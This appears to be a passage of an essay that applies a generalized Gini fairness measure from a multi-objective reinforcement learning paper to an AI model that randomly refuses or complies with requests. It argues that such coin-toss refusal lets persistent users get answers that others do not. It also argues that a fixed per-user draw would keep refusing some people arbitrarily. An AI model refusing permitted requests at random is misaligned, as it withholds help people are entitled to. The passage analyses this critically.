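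Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, measure fairness with a generalized Gini function, which sorts a policy's average scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the greatest weight. They prove that some stochastic policy always scores at least as high on this measure as the best deterministic one. This is true because a deterministic policy is a special case of a stochastic one, but a stochastic policy can also score higher. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, refusing and complying each score 0.3, and an even mixture of the two scores 0.5.

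In their experiments, a method with stochastic policies scored highest on fairness in two simulated tasks, protecting two endangered species and gathering resources. In the resource task, however, its results varied more between objectives than those of their deterministic methods.

This kind of fairness is a balance between the average scores on each objective. If we instead apply the same function to each response, the coin toss between refusing and complying scores 0.3 every time, while a partial answer worth (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.4. If the objectives stand for different people, the function does measure fairness between them. But it still compares what each person gets on average, so it wouldn't show that one of them got a refusal on the single occasion that mattered.

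Repeated requests also weaken the argument from equal chances. If each fresh draw has a 10% chance of success, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, so the policy favours people with time and persistence. A fixed draw for each user would make the chances equal again, but the model would then keep refusing the same people a question it answers for others, for reasons unrelated to them.
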